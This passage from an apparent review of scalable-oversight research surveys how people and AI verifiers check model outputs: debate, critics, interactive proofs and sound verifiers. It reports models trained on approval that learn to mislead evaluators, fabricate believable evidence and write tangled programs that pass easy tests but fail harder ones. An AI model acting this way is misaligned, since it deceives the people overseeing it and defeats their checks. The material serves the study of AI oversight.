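| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

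Training barely changed how often the models were correct. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers using only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase in acceptance doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. Training therefore removed the kind of self-contradiction that had kept many of Si and colleagues' fact-checkers from being misled.

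In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they trained the model using the two easiest tests in the benchmark as a substitute for human approval. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

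Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers fooled people far less often.

The training set-up had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before the model received it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write answers that sound correct.

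Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model that could fit them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no gain. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had in the original experiment, so that pattern depended on more than the missing text. They also found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long documents either.

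Chandna and colleagues did not do corrected runs for the task-specific reward model or the programming task, and they did not repeat the tests with people. Their criticism is mostly about how often ordinary training produces misleading models, so the human judgements are still useful evidence of how well people resist such models. A model that couldn't find the right answer and earned its reward only by sounding right was in much the same position as a sneaky prover.

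*RLHS* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval on first reading is a weak check. In its shopping scenarios, ten people used a model trained on immediate feedback and ten used a model trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. The model trained on immediate feedback got slightly higher ratings at first, but its hindsight ratings were significantly lower.

### One adviser or two

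People may judge a persuasive argument better if someone else argues the opposite. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debating team. A judge who had not read a science-fiction story chose between two answers to a question about it. The advisers had read the story and could support their arguments with short verbatim quotes.

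In some sessions, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. In others, two advisers debated, each defending a different answer. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Each adviser's score depended on the probability the judge finally gave their answer, so a dishonest adviser gained by being convincing.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with one adviser. Chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. Single advisers who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Given the 74% accuracy across all single-adviser sessions, judges must have been wrong in about 12% of those with an honest adviser.

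Michael and colleagues classified the sessions that judges got wrong, about 25 with a single adviser and about 25 debates. In 52% of the single-adviser sessions, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had neglected important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

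The benefit of a second adviser disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of debates between two copies of GPT-4 and in 80% of sessions with one copy. A single GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of the sessions in which it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of those in which it defended the right one. A second adviser may add little until the first is good at deceiving. The experiment used the 2023 version of GPT-4, whose weakness at deception is poor evidence about newer models.

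The comparison was not a clean experiment because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the single-adviser sessions only in June. Judges and advisers therefore had more practice by the time of those sessions, which could have helped either side. Khan and colleagues (2024) later tested the same two arrangements with language models as the advisers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* recounts that judges were again less accurate with a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, than in debates. Khan and colleagues' paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also found that judges answered more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive. A persuasive adviser working alone can mislead a judge, but persuasive skill in a debate also helps the honest side.

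### Help from a critic

A critic only has to point out flaws in someone else's solution, while debate needs a second model that can defend a rival answer. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. Wen and colleagues say that this work, unlike most research on helping human checkers, included subtle, misleading errors in its tests.

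Training a critic requires examples of flawed work whose flaws are already known. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) got some of these by having people plant bugs in model-written programs, so nobody had to find the bugs first. But planted bugs reflect what people think a subtle bug looks like. Kirchner and colleagues propose training critics on a sneaky prover's solutions, which would include mistakes that had fooled a verifier, though so far only a small one.

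Critics also report problems that don't exist, as those of McAleese and colleagues sometimes did, and people may then reject good work. Suppose a person working alone accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones. A critic objects to 60% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, and the person rejects everything the critic objects to. If their errors are independent, the person now accepts 12% of wrong solutions and rejects 28% of correct ones.

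| | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Person with critic | 12% | 28% | 80% |

The average accuracy is the same, but the person with the critic is much less likely to accept a wrong solution and more likely to reject a correct one. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse the first error is than the second.

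Si and colleagues found a drawback of this kind. When they showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where its ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. Told to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one must have visited. This argument is easy to see through, but others were not. For a false claim about a baseball manager's ranking, ChatGPT invented a supporting fact that misled some participants.

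In 42% of the decisions whose reasons Si and colleagues analysed, people chose between the two sides by how compelling they sounded. In another 27%, both sides supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. People will lose that clue as models get better at defending whichever answer they are assigned.

### Whether people and models miss the same errors

OpenAI's method uses a small model as a stand-in for a person, so it matters whether the same solutions fool both. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation, texts that convinced a model were only slightly more likely to convince people. The study used a language-model judge to decide which model-written texts were believable, then had people rate texts that the judge had accepted and rejected. An accepted text had a 59% chance of getting a higher human rating than a rejected one, where 50% would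 mean no relationship. Other participants chose between an accepted and a rejected text. On the 46 pairs where both annotators agreed, they preferred the accepted text 29 times, which could easily happen by chance.

In mathematics the agreement is closer but still incomplete. For *GTBench* (2026), three human experts and a language-model judge marked the same proofs in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Agreement between the judge and two of the experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (Cohen's kappa). The experts and the judge usually identified the same kind of failure in a topic. In one topic, though, the experts found invented facts where the judge found the wrong method, which may mean that the judge has trouble detecting subtle errors in definitions.

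*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that human graders judged 90.4% of model-written proofs correctly and GPT-5 judged 89.3% correctly, although on different sets of proofs. These averages don't show how much a person adds to the model, because that depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same proofs.

The model's failures can also be concentrated on hard problems, where checking matters most. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two hard problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. Every attempt contained a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them, about 15%. Giving it a correct solution or taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix this. The paper recommends human checking when correct proofs are rare.

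People have weaknesses that a mathematical verifier may not share. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and reported that the work overwhelmed them. But an attentive person would not make the mistake of the judge that accepted a stock opening phrase on most questions. So the two kinds of verifier should catch some of each other's errors.

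*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared three language models with 19 undergraduates to find which model judged most like the students and could stand in for people. The students and models rated answers to the same 40 competition problems, with and without a written justification. A model that agrees with the students on ordinary answers might still respond differently from them to an answer written to fool either the model or the students.

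### How the conditions compare

The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted or, for the debates, the share of wrong verdicts. It can't be used to rank the main human experiments, because they differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Time per item | Could people find the answer themselves? | What shaped the misleading text | Opposing voice | Accepted |
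|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot | 1 minute | Usually | Training to fool a small model | No | Apparently rising over the rounds |
| Palod and colleagues, case for the answer | About 2 minutes | Rarely | A request to defend the answer | No | 58% |
| Si and colleagues, explanation | About 1 minute, no limit | Sometimes | Accidental mistakes | No | 65% |
| Wen and colleagues, passages | 3 minutes | Rarely | Training on predicted approval | No | 65–70% |
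| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 minutes | Partly, by running tests | Training to pass two easy tests | No | 48% |
| Michael and colleagues, one adviser | No limit, penalty per round | No | A person trying to deceive | No | 40% |
| Michael and colleagues, debate | No limit, penalty per round | No | A person trying to deceive | Yes | 16% |

No experiment here varied the time limit on its own. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had ten minutes and could run code, yet they accepted almost half of the wrong programs. So more time doesn't help much if the prover has learned which checks people tend to make. Knowledge of the subject made a large difference in Palod and colleagues' data, but the people who knew the answer may also have been judging easier problems.

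The evidence on training for approval and on adding an opposing argument is better, because it comes from comparisons within an experiment. Training for approval raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 18 to 24 points in all three of Wen and colleagues' settings. An opposing argument helped people resist skilled human deceivers and catch ChatGPT's mistakes, but it also led them to reject more correct answers.

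A verifier trained on sneaky solutions judges alone, and the solutions come from a prover trained to fool it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were in nearly the same position, except that the models they evaluated were trained against a reward model or a pair of tests instead of the evaluators. OpenAI's pilot contractors judged solutions from a prover trained against a reader much weaker than a person. If persuasiveness transfers as weakly as *Beyond Belief* suggests, people should catch such solutions more easily than ones from a prover trained against people.

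The verifier also has practice, which most of these people lacked. Michael and colleagues' judges came closest, because they learned the right answer after every session and faced advisers who were trying to deceive them. Even so, a lone dishonest adviser succeeded 40% of the time. But the 413 sessions were split among 19 people, only about 22 each, while OpenAI's verifier trained on solutions to more than 50,000 problems. None of these experiments measured whether longer practice against a sneaky prover would make people harder to fool.

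## Verifiers that question the prover

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who questioned a single adviser chose their questions by intuition, so a dishonest adviser could often steer them away from the decisive passage. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, rely on questions that the verifier picks at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

Suppose a taster claims that two wines differ, but the host can't taste a difference. The host flips a coin out of the taster's sight, pours a glass from one bottle or the other depending on the result, and asks which it is. The taster can answer correctly every time if the wines differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten glasses right. A written description of the difference would be much weaker evidence, since the taster could write one about identical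 wines.

### Neural interactive proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day train neural networks to hold exchanges in which a verifier questions a prover. The verifier isn't given questions to ask, so it has to learn useful ones from labelled examples. The protocols they compare differ in the number of provers, the provers' objectives, and whether the verifier can ask questions.

| Protocol | Provers | Can the verifier ask questions? | Problems it covers in theory |
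|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | One, who wants acceptance | No | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One helpful and one misleading; the verifier hears from one of them at random | No | MA |
| Debate | Two, who defend opposite answers | Yes | PSPACE |
| Single-prover questioning | One, who wants acceptance | Yes | PSPACE |
| Two-prover questioning | Two, who both want acceptance but can't communicate | Yes | NEXP |

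The last column lists classes of problems, from narrowest to broadest. MA extends NP, the class with quickly checkable proofs, to verifiers that use randomness and sometimes make mistakes. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains problems whose proofs may be far too long for the verifier to read. These results assume provers with unlimited computing power and a verifier that can run any fast program, so a small neural network may learn much less.

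Debate protects the verifier by giving the provers opposed goals, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In two-prover questioning, the provers share a goal and may agree on a story beforehand. The protection comes instead from keeping them apart while the verifier questions them.

Suppose the provers claim to have coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. The map has four countries that all border one another, so this is impossible. A lone prover asked about one border can always name two different colours. The verifier therefore picks a border at random, asks one prover for the colours of both countries, and asks the other for the colour of just one of them.

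The prover asked about one country doesn't know which border the verifier picked, so its answers form a fixed colouring of the map, in which at least two of the four countries share a colour. The map has six borders, so the verifier picks a matching pair at least one time in six. If the other prover names two different colours for that pair, at least one of them contradicts the fixed colouring, and the verifier has at least an even chance of having asked about that country. The verifier therefore catches the provers at least one time in twelve, and 35 rounds reduce their chance of escaping to below 5%. Two copies of the same language model could play the provers, because the argument allows them to plan together.

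For single-prover questioning, Hammond and Adam-Day use worst-case losses. The verifier's loss is its error rate on the "yes" instance it handles worst plus its error rate on the "no" instance it handles worst. The prover's loss is the first rate minus the second. If the verifier rejects its hardest correct program 10% of the time and accepts its hardest faulty one 20% of the time, the verifier's loss is 0.3 and the prover's is −0.1. The verifier's loss is high if any program always fools it, even a rare one that would barely affect an average.

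They prove that the players are approximately at a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier exactly when they form a valid proof system, meaning that the two error rates add up to less than one. This result fixes the mismatch they found in single-message games. But their tolerance for "approximately" admits any verifier whose loss is below one, which is close to the definition of a valid system. A verifier that rejects 40% of correct programs and accepts 50% of faulty ones would pass. The theorem therefore gives training a target but doesn't show that training will reach a low error rate.

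### Graphs and faulty programs

In their simpler experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day use pairs of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The verifier has to decide whether the two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their points. They generated 10,000 pairs, with 7 to 11 points per graph, and chose them so that the verifier's small network couldn't tell every pair apart by itself.

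The verifier can test whether two graphs match by pointing to a random point in one and asking the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the prover keeps finding a similar point, the graphs probably match. With single-prover questioning, the verifier learned to classify valid pairs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement, including two-prover questioning, which is the most powerful in theory. The verifier can't ask questions in the single-message game, and Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. Questioning helped most when the verifier's network was too small to solve the problem alone.

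The other experiment is closer to practical use. Hammond and Adam-Day took programming problems with solutions written by people and had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug in a copy of each solution. They kept copies that were still valid code but failed at least one test. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o argued that the program was correct, whether or not it was, while GPT-4o-mini asked questions and gave a verdict. Over eight rounds, the researchers kept the exchanges that had earned a model its reward and fine-tuned the original models on them.

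Every protocol beat a verifier that had trained alone, and the two questioning protocols did best, improving accuracy by about 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time, and two-prover questioning had the fewest.

Debate did worse because its verifier rejected too many programs. The prover arguing for rejection needs to find only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. Training made this bias worse, because a verifier that rejects most programs is right mainly about faulty ones, so it trains mostly on exchanges that end in rejection and learns to reject even more. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing the verifier's verdict with the right answer in 80% of the exchanges at first, then gradually reducing that share to zero.

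The correction reduced the number of hopeless cases under every protocol, especially debate. It also made the verifier that trained alone much more accurate, while changing the average accuracy of the questioning protocols only slightly, so part of the 11% gain came from a poorly trained baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day tested each verifier with the provers it had trained alongside, rather than freezing the verifier and training a new prover against it, so the results don't measure robustness in Kirchner and colleagues' sense.

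A verifier can also ask a good question and then ignore the answer. In one debate from before training, the task was to pick numbers so that the medians of all consecutive stretches of the list averaged within 1 of a target. The verifier asked for an example where the program might fail. The prover arguing for rejection gave the list 4, 5, 3, 6 with a target of 4, wrote out ten medians, and warned that their average could fall outside the range from 3 to 5. They average 4.4, which is inside the range, but the verifier still rejected the program.

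### A verifier that nobody trains

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. A person writes the verifier as a program and proves it sound. The trained model then answers a question and has to convince the verifier that its answer is right.

Lecture slides from MIT define soundness to mean that, for any input and any incorrect output, no lying prover convinces the verifier with probability above a small number δ. This probability is over the verifier's own coin flips. The proof of soundness concerns only the verifier's program, so it holds whatever the model's weights are, even if someone trains the model to deceive. A faulty model can cause the verifier to reject correct answers, but it can't cause the verifier to accept a wrong one with probability above δ.

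The guarantee for correct answers is weaker. Amit and colleagues require the model to answer correctly and prove its answer with high probability on a random input, so the model may fail on unusual ones. They train it by transcript learning, in which it imitates recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted, or by reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, in which it is rewarded when the verifier accepts.

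In some of the experiments above, rewarding a model with a language-model judge's verdicts caused training to collapse because the model found phrases that the judge always accepted. A sound verifier has no such phrases for training to reinforce. If δ is 0.001, a wrong answer earns an average reward of at most 0.001, however the model words it.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. These proofs can be very short. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, it is enough to show that 12 divides both and that 84 − 2 × 36 = 12. The equation implies that any number dividing both 84 and 36 also divides 12, so no larger common divisor exists. A prover that claimed 6 would need integers a and b for which 84a + 36b = 6, and none exist because 84a + 36b is always a multiple of 12.

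Someone has to write such a verifier for every task. Hammond and Adam-Day hypothesise that learned verifiers will scale better to real systems, but they lack the proof.

### When the verifier is a person who makes mistakes

Unlike a program, a person carrying out checks may misread a record or lose concentration. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out what can still be guaranteed despite such mistakes. A language model makes a claim, which stays fixed during the review. In each round the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries the check out. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one check fails or the allotted rounds run out.

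The calculation needs two numbers for each check. One, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The other, c, is the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim is sure to fail only if the check hits the error and the person makes no mistake, so its chance of passing is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. To keep false acceptance below a chosen level δ, the person accepts when the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

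Suppose the claim is false and the evidence is currently M. The next check raises it to M/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops it to zero, so on average it is no higher than M. Across many reviews of false claims, the average therefore never rises above the starting value of 1. If more than 5% of those reviews reached 20, the average would exceed 1, so at most 5% can. This bound holds however the model adapts its answers and whenever the person stops.

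A true claim has to pass every check. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, the claim passes n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. More checks lower the risk of accepting a false claim but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. In a small version, the organiser lists ten requirements, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap", and the schedule violates one of them. Each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. A draw misses the violation with chance 0.9. With perfect checking, the chance of missing it every time is 5.2% after 28 rounds and 4.7% after 29, so the organiser needs 29 passed checks to bring that chance below 5%.

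If the organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly, q̄ rises from 0.9 to 0.901. Twenty-nine checks are still enough, but the bound on false acceptance rises to 4.9%, and a schedule with no conflicts is accepted only about 75% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, assuming that the model always answers adequately.

| Checks carried out correctly | Passed checks needed | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
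|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 4.7% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 29 | 4.7% | 97.1% |
| 99% | 29 | 4.9% | 74.7% |
| 95% | 31 | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| 90% | 32 | 4.9% | 3.4% |

An organiser who knows their own error rate can keep false acceptance below 5% with a few extra checks, but their mistakes can still cause true claims to be rejected. An organiser who wrongly assumes perfect checking stops at 29 checks, and if only 90% of those are correct, the bound on false acceptance is 6.5%. The formula assumes that every mistake passes a false claim or fails a true one. Someone who misreads a time will often reach the right verdict anyway, so the table gives worst-case limits rather than expected rates.

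In this example, the organiser would do better to check each of the ten requirements once, which takes ten checks instead of 29. At 99% reliability, a schedule with a violation would pass at most 1% of the time, and a sound schedule at least 90% of the time. When the only guarantee is that one item on a list is wrong, random draws need about three times as many checks as the list has items. In Zhang and colleagues' example, there are 100 requirements and the organiser is right 90% of the time. The organiser needs 332 passed checks to accept a schedule, and they point out that an organiser with 20 rounds would have to reject every schedule.

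### Where a known chance of exposure comes from

Random checks work better when one mistake makes many of them fail. Suppose a model claims that a 20 × 20 table of numbers is the product of two others. A person can check this by picking a random string of 20 zeros and ones, multiplying both sides of the equation by it, and comparing the results. If the claimed product contains a mistake, at least half of all strings expose it. To see why, pick a column with a wrong entry and keep the other 19 digits of the string fixed. Switching the digit for that column changes the difference between the two results, so at most one of the digit's two values can make them match.

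Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with doing the whole multiplication, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. They assume that a person gets the whole multiplication right 93.8% of the time and each small check right about 99% of the time. The five checks then accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time, meeting both targets. Doing the whole multiplication could let through 6.2% of false claims, above the 5% limit. This result depends on the assumed reliability figures. If the full multiplication were half as demanding in their model, it would also meet both targets and do better than the five checks on true claims.

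In both examples, the chance of exposing an error is known before the model replies and doesn't depend on the reply. The organiser writes the list of requirements, draws from it at random and trusts only the original records. If the model wrote the list, it could leave out the violated requirement, and every requirement drawn would pass.

Follow-up questions have the same weakness, because the model's answers influence what the person asks next. Zhang and colleagues allow them only alongside random checks. If the organiser draws a random requirement half the time and follows a hunch the other half, the ten-requirement example needs 59 passed checks instead of 29, because checks based on hunches provide no guaranteed evidence. In practice, following a hunch may well reveal the conflict sooner.

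For some reasoning in ordinary language, a random check has a known minimum chance of finding an error. If a report makes 50 factual statements about a fixed set of documents and at least one is wrong, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding an error. The same applies to a worked solution if a reader can judge each step alone. But Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The verdicts varied widely, and combining them gave an unreliable result.

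Many arguments have no complete list to sample from. A proof may skip a case, or a business plan may rest on an assumption that it never mentions, and a reader who samples from the text can't find what was left out. Hammond and Adam-Day's programs are difficult for another reason. The researchers asked for bugs that would show up on only a small fraction of inputs, and unless the verifier knows that fraction, it can't know the chance that a test on a random input will expose the bug. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover claims about how a program behaves on every input, contested judgements, or creative work.

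The bound on human mistakes is just as hard to establish. It has to hold against a model that gives accurate answers but arranges them to be confusing, so a study's average success rate across participants wouldn't be enough. Each guarantee also covers only one fixed claim. If a person rejects a schedule and the model submits a revised one, the revision carries its own 5% risk, and the risk accumulates over repeated attempts as it would with any other verifier.

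### Simulations without people

The paper's simulations used language models instead of people. One model answered a question, and another challenged the weakest part of its argument before accepting or rejecting the answer. The verifier didn't draw random checks or add up evidence, and it could accept without asking anything. The simulations therefore test ordinary questioning and provide little evidence about the guarantee.

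The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer without the prover changing it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the other questions are 513 multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% of 151 | 14.9% of 47 |
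| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% of 153 | 4.4% of 45 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.4% of 190 | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% of 96 | 32.1% of 417 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% of 215 | 36.9% of 298 |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its J was about −0.07, compared with 0.52 on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. If so, questioning the prover couldn't help, because Haiku couldn't judge the replies.

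Haiku accepted 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on GPQA, but fewer than 10% of the wrong answers that Sonnet deliberately defended in the two deception tests described earlier. This is probably because Sonnet defended a wrong answer to every question, including easy ones where Haiku could spot the error, while its honest mistakes were on harder questions. The low rates for deliberate deception may therefore understate the risk on the questions where people most need help. With only 47 honest mistakes, chance could also explain the gap.

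Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would assign people to review a claim in one of three ways: all at once, through small checks on evidence supplied in advance, or through the same checks on evidence the model supplies on request. All three groups would have the same total time. Recording each check would show whether a true claim failed because the model gave a poor answer or because the person made a mistake.
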